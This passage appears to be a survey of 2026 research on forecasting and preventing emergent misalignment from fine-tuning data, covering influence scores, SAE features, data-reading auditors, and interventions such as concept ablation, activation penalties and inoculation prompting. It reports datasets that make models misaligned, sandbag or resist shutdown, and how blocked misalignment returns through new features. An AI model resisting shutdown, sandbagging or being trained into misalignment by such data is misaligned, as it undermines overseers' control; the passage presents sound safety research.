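When half the responses in a dataset are flawed, a score can do well just by separating them from the sound ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, set a harder problem by using only flawed responses. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each of the OpenAI group's datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education.

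To define the behaviour, they had the misaligned model answer each of 44 test questions ten times and had Qwen3 32B grade how aligned each answer was. They then combined the gradients of the answers, giving opposite signs to answers that were better and worse than the average for their question. This cancels much of what answers to the same question share, such as their subject and the fact that they give advice, which reduces the problem of shared words without using a feature.

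The researchers tried several ways of removing a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times for each, with different random seeds and data orders. They used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, as a comparison.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
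| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores therefore pick out examples with different effects, though removing the worst fifth still leaves a badly misaligned model. The differences are larger when the model is trained on only a small part of the data. Training on the most influential tenth raised the share of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Misalignment tended to fall from each tenth of the ranking to the next, so the scores are also informative about examples in the middle.

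Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns to give bad career advice. After training on only the least influential fifth of the data, the model gave bad answers to just under 80% of held-out career questions, compared with about 95% after training on the whole dataset. Some low-scoring examples may be less effective at teaching the narrow task.

The method that best identifies bad advice is not necessarily the best at finding the examples that misalign a model. In a dataset with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. Yet removing the fifth of examples ranked highest by influence functions reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth ranked highest by WildGuard, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice.

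### Influential examples differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten Qwen and Llama models. In all of them, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth, but the influence rankings differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85.

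Retraining confirmed that the disagreement was real, because filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually changed OLMo's misalignment less than filtering with its own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. These results are direct evidence that the effect of a training example depends on the model as well as the text, which the insecure-code replications could only suggest.

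The researchers also looked for a property that people could recognise in the influential examples. A language model rated how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and confident each piece of advice was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were of little use for identifying influential examples.

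The examples at the two ends of the ranking give a similar impression. One of the most influential tells a paralegal who wants to work in technology to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. Another suggests explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and another suggests beginners' Excel classes to someone who asked for rigorous training in risk analysis.

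This seems to conflict with the OpenAI group's finding that subtly wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The two results may be compatible, since the OpenAI group compared whole datasets in a different model, while Paulo and colleagues compared examples within a dataset. But they are a reason not to rely on a simple rule about which bad advice is most dangerous.

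Influence scores may reflect a combination of properties that the ratings didn't capture, or they may depend on how each model represents the advice, in a way that has no simple description. Paulo and colleagues say they found no convincing explanation. Their method also scores each example separately, so it can't show whether two kinds of example are more harmful together than apart.

### Tracing misalignment features to web pages

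Both of these studies trace a behaviour to the fine-tuning data. Vetter and colleagues looked further back, to the pretraining data. Their steering experiments suggested that misalignment comes from features the model learned in pretraining. If so, some kinds of pretraining text should activate those features strongly.

The actual pretraining data of their four models is secret, so they used a million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They scored each page for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment in steering tests:

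score of page y for feature i = average strength of feature i over all tokens in y

This is an SAE version of the vector filter, and it needs no gradients. It can still be slow on large collections, since scoring all the pages took up to about eight days for Gemma 3 27B.

The highest-scoring pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Pages about getting round restrictions activated the jailbreak features. Some features responded to a tone rather than a subject, so their top pages covered many topics.

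High scores don't prove that these pages taught the model the feature. Testing this directly would require removing such pages from the pretraining data and training a new model, which the researchers could not afford. Instead, they fine-tuned the existing models on the pages.

The scores predicted well which features would grow. After fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages, that feature was more active on the test prompts in 21 of 23 cases. In eight of these, the increase was among the 200 largest.

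The results for behaviour were different. For three of the features, the researchers had a language model write a suitable user prompt for each page and clean up the text while keeping its content and tone. As an alternative, they had GPT-4o mini write a new prompt and response inspired by the page. They did the same with random pages. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate.

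| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up pages, high-scoring | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Cleaned-up pages, random | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| New responses based on high-scoring pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New responses based on random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. The new responses misaligned it while leaving most answers coherent. They caused much less misalignment than bad professional advice, which had produced rates of 25% to 35% in the same model. Data based on one Gemma model's feature also misaligned the other Gemma model, so the effect did not depend on matching the pages to a particular model's SAE.

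The content of the pages evidently has some effect. Over the four comparisons with the two Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with responses based on high-scoring pages as with responses based on random ones. But the SAE scores may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also had language models rate the high-scoring pages for quality and misalignment, and kept the best 1,000. The random pages apparently did not go through this selection. Each result also comes from a single training run.

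A developer who scored these pages before fine-tuning would have correctly expected the features to grow, but been wrong to expect coherent misalignment from the human-written versions. A feature's average activation doesn't measure whether the text has the form of an assistant's response or whether the model can learn from it without losing its ability to answer questions. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the new responses worked because of their format or because a language model had written them.

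### Which scores are available before training

As the researchers used them, the scores divide as follows.

| Score | Available before fine-tuning? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Yes | A trait direction |
| Projection difference | Yes | A trait direction and the model's own responses |
| Average SAE feature strength | Yes, once the feature is known | Vetter and colleagues found the features by fine-tuning and steering |
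| Goodfire's behaviour vector | No | Responses from the trained model |
| Influence functions | No | The trained model's weights and answers |
| Concept Influence | No | The trained model's weights and answers, and a feature |

A developer could instead compute the gradients at the original model's weights, but these gradients would describe the first step of fine-tuning rather than its end. Nadaf's forecasts for insecure code also described the first step, and they failed to predict how the trained models behaved. Gradients from the original model could still be useful where activations fail, as in some of Hadley and Gultepe's tests on lists of numbers.

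Another option is to fine-tune a smaller model first and use its influence scores as a forecast to choose data for a larger one. The results of Paulo and colleagues suggest that these scores would help, but less than the larger model's own, and that a smaller model from the same family is not reliably better for this than one from a different family.

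## Forecasts made by reading the data instead of the activations

A developer could also have a language model read the training data and predict what the data will teach. This requires no SAE, trait direction or access to the weights of the model being fine-tuned. The comparisons described so far gave the models reading the data little chance to succeed. For instance, Wang and colleagues removed the visible clues from the data before testing MDF against GPT-4o.

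*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test of forecasts made by reading the data. (This is a different group from Runjin Chen's, which introduced persona vectors.) Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

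Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one field, such as flattering business advice or overconfident financial forecasts. The researchers kept only examples that an automated safety reviewer did not flag. Six more datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two collections of real training data, Dolci and UltraChat, and most of these have some flawed examples mixed in.

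### When a failure counts as more common

For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In one sycophancy question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the plan. Each model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning.

An increase counts only if it passes two tests. It must be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it must be larger than

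threshold = μ + K × s

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless factual datasets cause in the same model. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless datasets would pass at most 5% of the time. Suppose a model gives 3% misaligned answers before training, μ is 0.2 percentage points, s is 0.3 and K is 2. The threshold is then 0.8 points, so a rise to 4.5% could count but a rise to 3.5% could not.

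In 15% of the cases that counted, the rate rose by less than one percentage point. Leaving those cases out barely changed the results.

Chen and colleagues developed their forecasters using the 12 weaker models. They then tested the forecasters on 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets that they had held back. The failure became more common in 95 of the 426 cases (22%).

### AUROC and the Brier score

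AUROC is the same metric as the AUC used earlier. Here it measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The Brier score also checks whether the probabilities themselves are right:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the failure increased and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 and 0.3 to two cases where the failure increased, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two where it did not. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, and the Brier score is 0.205. Halving every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to 0.314.

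A forecaster who always answered 22% on this test would get a Brier score of about 0.173, which is a more useful comparison than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

### Reading alone works poorly

Chen and colleagues gave 17 frontier models a description of each question, 100 training examples and the target model's failure rate before training, but none of the 17 ranked the cases well.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
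|---|---|
| Target models predicting their own changes | 0.448 |
| Best prompted frontier model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals described below | 0.785 |
| Auditor's ratings and a regression | 0.801 |

Showing the prompted models more examples did not improve their forecasts. The low score for self-prediction does not prove that models lack special knowledge of themselves, because the target models were also weaker than the other forecasters.

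The results from weaker models helped a lot, and most of the gain came from the first one. But getting even one result requires fine-tuning a model on the dataset. The best method avoids this, although it uses results from other datasets.

### The auditor and its four signals

In the best method, GPT-5 acts as an auditor. It samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, searches the rest for patterns, and writes a report of at most 200 words. For the flattering business advice, it reported that nearly every response endorsed the user's view, even when users held opposite views, a pattern that is much easier to see across many examples than in one.

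A second language model reads the report and some of the examples, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherently and deliberately the data pushes towards each failure mode. The researchers average five such ratings. They then combine four signals:

- α is how often this failure mode became more common in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- γ is the rating for this failure mode.
- B is the dataset's highest rating for any failure mode.
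- b is how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before training.

A logistic regression turns these into a forecast:

log-odds of an increase = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. If α is also one standard deviation below average, meaning the failure mode seldom increases, the forecast falls to 26%.

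B has the largest weight because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. B's correlation with the number of failure modes that increased was 0.79. Flattering business advice might make a model more deceptive without containing any deception, in which case B would indicate the risk but γ for deception would not. Chen and colleagues, like the OpenAI group, attribute these joint failures to the model adopting a misaligned character.

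The weights make B look more important than it is, though. B and γ have a correlation of 0.97, so either can replace the other. Removing B raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.809, while removing α lowered it to 0.655.

The next table shows how much reading the data adds. The last column compares only questions about the same failure mode, the comparison a developer needs when choosing between datasets. These regressions used slightly less training data than the one that reached 0.801.

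| Signals | Reads the dataset? | AUROC | AUROC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | No | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| α and b | No | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| α, B and b | Yes | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| All four | Yes | 0.797 | 0.792 |

A forecaster that uses only the usual frequency of each failure does better than every prompted frontier model. The prompted models may therefore have failed partly because they lacked those frequencies. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given all four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did. But its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than always predicting 22%. The regression scored 0.134.

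Reading the data helps identify dangerous datasets. It is little help in predicting which models they will affect, because α, γ and B are the same for every model. Only b differs, and its effect is small and uncertain. Chen and colleagues attributed as much as 40% of the variation in outcomes to particular combinations of model and dataset. Some of that variation is noise, but a forecaster that treats all models alike cannot predict the rest.

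### Using the forecasts to remove examples

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean datasets. A classifier reads each example together with the forecast and the reasons for it, and drops examples that show a predicted failure. The process repeats until no failure mode has an unusually high forecast.

They first tried the classifier on a mixture of harmless answers, flattering business advice and sandbagging, which here means deliberately weak help with code. Without the forecast, the classifier found 2% of the sandbagging examples. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecast raised it to 21%.

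The researchers then cleaned 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, which removed 244 of them. As a control, they removed 244 at random instead. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Filtered by forecast | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
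| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Removing random conversations, which should make little difference, doubled the increase in Qwen3.5-4B and nearly halved it in GPT-4.1. Effects of this size may depend heavily on chance, which also weakens the case for the filter. The filter worked more convincingly when 10% of the data was flattering business advice, reducing the increase by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron.

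The benefit did not clearly carry over to conversation. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. In Petri, one model holds long conversations with the model being tested, and a judge scores how worrying the tested model's behaviour is from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered set. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. In conversations limited to ten turns, the filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one.

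One likely reason is that UltraChat contained little harmful material to remove. Another is that the forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, which may poorly predict what a model does when it writes freely. If so, the AUROC of 0.801 also overstates how well the method predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

### Side effects of ordinary-looking data

Reading the data works well on this benchmark's flawed datasets because the flaw is visible in the responses. The 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues released are harder to judge by reading because they look like ordinary training data. The researchers found them with automated searches that tested each candidate on a small Qwen model. After training on one dataset that mostly gives help with cooking, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home.

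Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and chose which of eight behaviours it would cause. All three chose wrongly for 20% of the datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote up to four guesses per dataset without a list to choose from, and for 19% of the datasets none of its guesses matched the actual behaviour.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to make the same choice for 64 of the datasets. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because most of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model scored 57%, and guessing would have scored 12.5%.

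The 86% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.6 Sol often predicted that the fine-tuned model would resist being shut down, and 67% of the datasets in the study did cause this. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the human researchers. The 57% is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could read something specific in the data.

The share of datasets that all three auditors missed is also somewhat too high, because an auditor could name a real side effect and still be marked wrong. In a sample of 540 datasets from a later release with 18 behaviours, the share fell from 44% to 28% when any real side effect counted as correct. Some side effects also vary by chance between training runs, and no forecaster can predict that variation. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on those 540 datasets, only 66% clearly produced the intended behaviour a second time.

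For 72% of the side effects seen in the small Qwen model, the dataset also increased the behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried. They conclude that side effects are largely properties of the data, which would make it reasonable to predict them by reading it.

But the proportion was 84% for datasets whose effect the auditors identified and 53% for those that all three missed. The effects that are hardest to spot in the text seem to depend more on the model, so activations might help most with those. Ye and colleagues did not test this, because all of their forecasters read the data instead of using activations.

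### Training a model to predict itself

Chen and colleagues tested asking a model how fine-tuning would change it, and this worked badly. In a separate project, researchers trained models to make such predictions. They put examples from a dataset in the model's prompt, asked it a question from another field, and trained it to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on the dataset had given. For example, the prompt might contain bad career advice followed by a question about how much to invest. The correct prediction would be the reckless answer the fine-tuned copy gave.

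In-context learning is an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning. For example, insecure code in a prompt does not produce the broad misalignment that training on it does. The extra training teaches the model to correct for the difference.

The researchers used 100 fields of advice, half for training and half for testing. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict how harmful the fine-tuned copies' answers would be, and did better than the same model without the extra training. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did not learn to make useful predictions. A 14-billion-parameter model also predicted fairly well how everyday preferences carry over, such as from wanting to be an artist to handling stress through creative activities.

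A person could have guessed many of these results. The researchers tried to find more surprising cases, including some from the work on outdated bird names, but could not reproduce the effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method has therefore not been tested on surprising cases, where a forecast would be most useful.

Self-prediction falls between reading text and examining activations. It doesn't require inspecting the model's internals, but the prediction depends on how that model processes the examples, so it can differ between models, unlike an outside auditor's rating. Self-prediction also requires many rounds of fine-tuning to supply the correct answers, though later forecasts can reuse what the model learned from them.

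### A short trial run

In *TuneAhead*, Luo and colleagues describe each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size and share of near-duplicates. The other ten are measured over the first 100 training steps and include how steadily the loss falls. A set of decision trees then uses these numbers to predict the final score on MMLU. The method uses neither an auditor nor SAE features.

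On 370 new runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points using both the dataset measurements and the trial run, 3.50 using only the measurements, and 3.38 using only the trial run. The two evidently complement each other. The trial run shows how this model responds to this data, which the dataset measurements leave out.

A predictor for Llama-3-8B had a typical error of 5.02 points, and one for a smaller Qwen model had a typical error of 3.75. Luo and colleagues trained a new predictor for each model on a few hundred runs, and they attribute the larger errors to having fewer runs to learn from. A developer moving to a very different model would probably need to collect new results first.

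The predictions can save much computing time. If a developer wants only runs that will score at least 55%, *TuneAhead* selects 36% of the candidates, and these include 94.5% of the successful ones. It can also suggest repairs. In one failing run, 77% of the data was duplicated and the loss was unstable. After the researchers removed duplicates and outliers and lowered the learning rate, the final score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%.

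None of this shows whether a model will become misaligned, and Luo and colleagues warn against using *TuneAhead* as a safety filter. A developer could test the model for misalignment after a similar trial run, but this would save little training on small datasets. With the settings Chen and colleagues used for open models, training on 1,000 examples takes about 94 steps, fewer than the trial run. On larger datasets, a short trial could miss misalignment that appears late, as it did in DeepSeek-V3.1.

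### Would activations do better?

Nobody has run an activation-based method on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. They considered MDF, but it needs access to a model's activations, and they say much of their test set is proprietary models. The closest substitute they could run was b, the target model's failure rate before training, which had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself.

That result is not evidence against using activations. MDF runs the training data through the model, while b ignores the data and has the same value whether the developer plans to train on flattering business advice or on astronomy. Access to activations is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because someone could run MDF or the projection difference on four of the five models in the test set. Only GPT-4.1 is proprietary.

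There are good reasons to expect activations to add information that reading the data misses. A reader can't detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers, and it gives a dataset the same rating whichever model will train on it. Bad advice can also differ in ways that are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues produced misalignment rates as high as 60% or as low as 20% by choosing different 5% samples of the same bad data. Ratings of how wrong or harmful the advice was explained only part of such differences.

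In *Towards Monitoring Misaligned Reasoning Models*, Chan (2025) tried a related task, predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. Here too, activations gave better predictions, with a simple probe on them doing significantly better than people or language models that read the text. But this task concerns what a model is about to say, which is probably easier to predict than how training on thousands of examples will change it.

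Readers would still have practical advantages even if activations gave more accurate forecasts. An outside auditor can use a reader without access to the model's weights, and the same report can be used for every model. A reader can describe a problem for which nobody has extracted a direction. It can also infer intent from context, for instance when a user asks for insecure code to use in a class. It gives its reasons in plain language, so a developer can check them against the examples.

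The closest to a direct comparison is the earlier project on predicting changes in values, in which neither text embeddings nor activations consistently did better. But an embedding only summarises the text, so the project did not compare activations with a capable auditor reading the data.

A fair comparison would use the same models, datasets and outcomes for both approaches, and would give both the same record of earlier fine-tuning runs, since that record accounts for much of the regression's success. Anyone using activations would have to choose the layer, steering strength and any threshold before seeing the test results. The datasets should include number lists and ordinary-looking data as well as visibly flawed responses, and some should leave behaviour unchanged or improve it. The outcomes should include free conversation, given how little the filtering results carried over.

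The simplest first step would be to add the average projection difference to Chen and colleagues' regression as a fifth signal. If activations contain information that the text lacks, the improvement should be clearest on questions that share a dataset and failure mode but involve different models.

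## Using a forecast to change what the model learns

If a forecast correctly identifies the feature through which a model would learn an unwanted behaviour, then preventing fine-tuning from using that feature should prevent the behaviour and leave the intended skill intact. Intervening this way therefore tests the forecast and may also fix the problem. It is a stricter test than checking whether the feature grew, because many features grow during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour.

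### Removing a concept during training

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried this on insecure code. Their method, CAFT, removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1 and an activation a, the model continues its computation with

new a = a − (v · a) v

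If v is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (4, 2), the projection is 4 and the new activation is (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0. The gradients pass through the same operation, so moving the activation along v doesn't lower the loss, and training has to lower it in some other way. After training, the model runs without this operation.

The group found the directions in two ways. The first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer using this version must therefore fine-tune the model twice, once to find the directions and again to block them. The second uses SAE features. It could in principle work from the original model and the training data alone, which would make it a forecast, but the group also used the fine-tuned model's answers to generic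 chat prompts. In both versions, people read the texts that activated each candidate direction and kept the directions that looked misaligned, such as those for illegal activities, violence or secrets.

CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold, and the models still wrote insecure code. The PCA version worked better, reducing misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. CAFT models were also much less misaligned than models that had learned the coding flaw equally well from fewer examples, so learning from less data does not explain the result. Directions that people chose by reading worked better than random or top-ranked ones. Nadaf's similar experiment eliminated misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so CAFT is better evidence that a model can learn the narrow skill without the broad change.

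Two toy tasks test the same idea with training data that fits more than one rule. In the first, the model chooses the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically. In the second, it must answer one of two questions and ignore the other. A misleading cue, such as the usual gender of a profession, matched the right answer in every training example and the wrong answer in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, models mostly followed the cue. Removing the cue's features raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks. The method failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for these closely related ideas.

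### Penalising only the harmful increase

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a lighter intervention that leaves the features in place and adds a penalty when fine-tuning strengthens them. To choose the features, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and adapted the OpenAI group's selection procedure. They kept 20 SAE features that, when used for steering, could both misalign the original model and repair the misaligned one.

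During a new round of fine-tuning, they add λ times the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = average over tokens of Σ max(0, strength now − strength in the original model)²

For features that promote misalignment, the penalty counts only increases in activation. If such a feature rises from 0.5 to 1.5 on some token, it adds 1 to the penalty, and if it falls to 0.2, it adds nothing. For features that protect against misalignment, the penalty counts only decreases.

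On a separate set of test prompts, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no incoherence, and a much stronger one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a misaligned model to find these 20 features, but they then used the same features on other datasets, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Because they chose the features before training on those datasets, the choice amounts to a forecast for them. Across six datasets, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad answers only 4% less often. Penalising random features, or just those that had changed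 most, worked partly or not at all. These results strongly support the idea that different kinds of bad data misalign a model through some of the same features, although most of the datasets consist of bad advice and so resemble the one used to find the features.

The block held for one pass through the data. When training continued for further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three possible reasons:

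- The features might have changed their meaning. The SAE could still rebuild the activations well, which the researchers take as evidence against this. It is weak evidence, because an SAE can rebuild an activation accurately from features that no longer mean the same thing.
- Later layers might have learned to produce the behaviour without the blocked features. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers.
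- Earlier layers might have found other directions to carry the same signal. When the researchers repeated their search on the newly misaligned model, they found new features in the same layer that could steer misalignment. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

The third explanation fits best. Misalignment could arise through the original 20 features, but also in other ways, so a developer who forecast the effect of a long training run from those features alone would have been too optimistic.

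### Supplying the trait so that the model need not learn it

A seemingly opposite approach is to give the model the unwanted trait during training and take it away afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this with an instruction in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and left it out at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

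In the toy model described earlier, training pushes a feature in proportion to q − p, the gap between what the data contains and what the model predicts. An instruction to speak Spanish raises p, so Spanish answers leave a smaller gap and training pushes the Spanish feature less.

Suppose a model flatters the user 4% of the time (odds of 1 to 24), and the training data would raise this to 80% (4 to 1). Training then has to multiply the odds by 96. If an instruction to flatter in the training prompts already raises the rate to 40% (2 to 3), training only has to multiply the odds by 6 to reach 80%. If the same factor applies when the instruction is removed, the trained model's odds are 6 to 24, so it flatters 20% of the time instead of 80%.

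To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. The equivalent test with Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably right but incomplete.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tasks, and even harmless but unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the educational requests in the original insecure-code experiment worked the same way.

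Inoculation may confine a trait to certain prompts instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again when the prompt contained the training instruction, a harmless instruction of similar form, or one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented token in place of an ordinary instruction, reports the same weakness. Prompts that hinted at the token did not affect misalignment before fine-tuning on risky advice, but increased it afterwards.

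A developer therefore needs to know which prompts might bring the trait back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers are prompts whose activations are similar to those of the training instruction, and this similarity predicts how strong a trigger will be better than text comparisons do. The result concerns predicting when a trained model will show the trait, not what training will teach it.

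### Four ways to change a preference dataset's lesson

Bhalla and colleagues, whose forecasts compare chosen and rejected responses, treat inoculation as one of four ways to change what preference training teaches. Filtering removes the examples, or just the words, that carry the trait. Inoculation prompting supplies the trait in the prompt, while steering during training supplies it by adding the trait's direction to the activations. Runjin Chen's group introduced this steering technique with persona vectors. CAFT removes a direction instead of adding one, but both methods reduce the benefit of strengthening that direction during training.

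The fourth way, reward shaping, changes the loss. For DPO, it becomes

loss = −log σ(β · Δ + λ · (s₁ − s₂))

Here Δ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen response, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses along the trait's direction. With λ = 0 this is ordinary DPO. Each pair pushes the model in proportion to 1 − σ(…), which is 0.5 at the start of training. If the chosen response shows much more of the trait, so that the added term is 2, the push falls to 0.12, because the trait already accounts for the preference and the model has less to learn from the pair. Reversing the sign of λ raises the push to 0.88, so the same method can also strengthen a trait.

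To test all four, the researchers altered about 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's supervised examples and about 5% of its preference pairs to show one trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They had to alter the supervised examples too, because DPO can hardly strengthen something the model almost never does. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated test questions.

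Inoculation, steering and reward shaping substantially reduced most of the planted traits, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Filtering out individual words worked for the goblin trait, which depends on one word, but was less reliable for a diffuse trait such as formality. Goodfire presents the goblin test as validation of its whole method, including finding the problem. However, the researchers built each direction used in the interventions from examples written to show the trait they had planted. The tests therefore show that the interventions can work with the right direction, but provide little evidence that a forecast will identify that direction.

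### When one feature affects its neighbours

DPO on Dolci makes models use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. These are useful test cases because a simple text search can count them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to block one at a time and measured the effect on all five.

Word filtering and reward shaping worked best, often bringing formatting back to about its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy on general tests. But blocking one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. For instance, a linear probe trained to detect bold text acted more like a detector of formatted text in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced the formatting less, probably because the researchers used only one of the narrow features for each kind of formatting. A developer may therefore have to choose between selectivity and a larger reduction.

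The clearest success was with refusals. The researchers had forecast that DPO would weaken refusals. To test this, they removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly compared with the chosen one. Separately, they kept all the pairs and used reward shaping to favour refusals. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Model | Harmful responses, ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping | Harmless requests answered, filtering | Reward shaping |
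|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

Filtering reduced harmful responses to their pre-DPO level or lower in all four models. Removing one in twenty pairs was enough to do this, which is good evidence that the forecast identified the right ones. Reward shaping produced the safest models, and Bhalla and colleagues favour it. But three of those models refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO, so filtering looks like the better choice for a developer who wants to keep the model useful.

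Steering was less reliable. The researchers first steered the chosen responses away from refusal, hoping the model would compensate by learning to refuse more. The refusal direction had less effect on the trained model, which suggests that training had counteracted the added vector. Steering the rejected responses worked better, reducing Tulu's rate of harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% when steering the chosen responses. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and the researchers left it out of these results.

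### What a failed intervention shows

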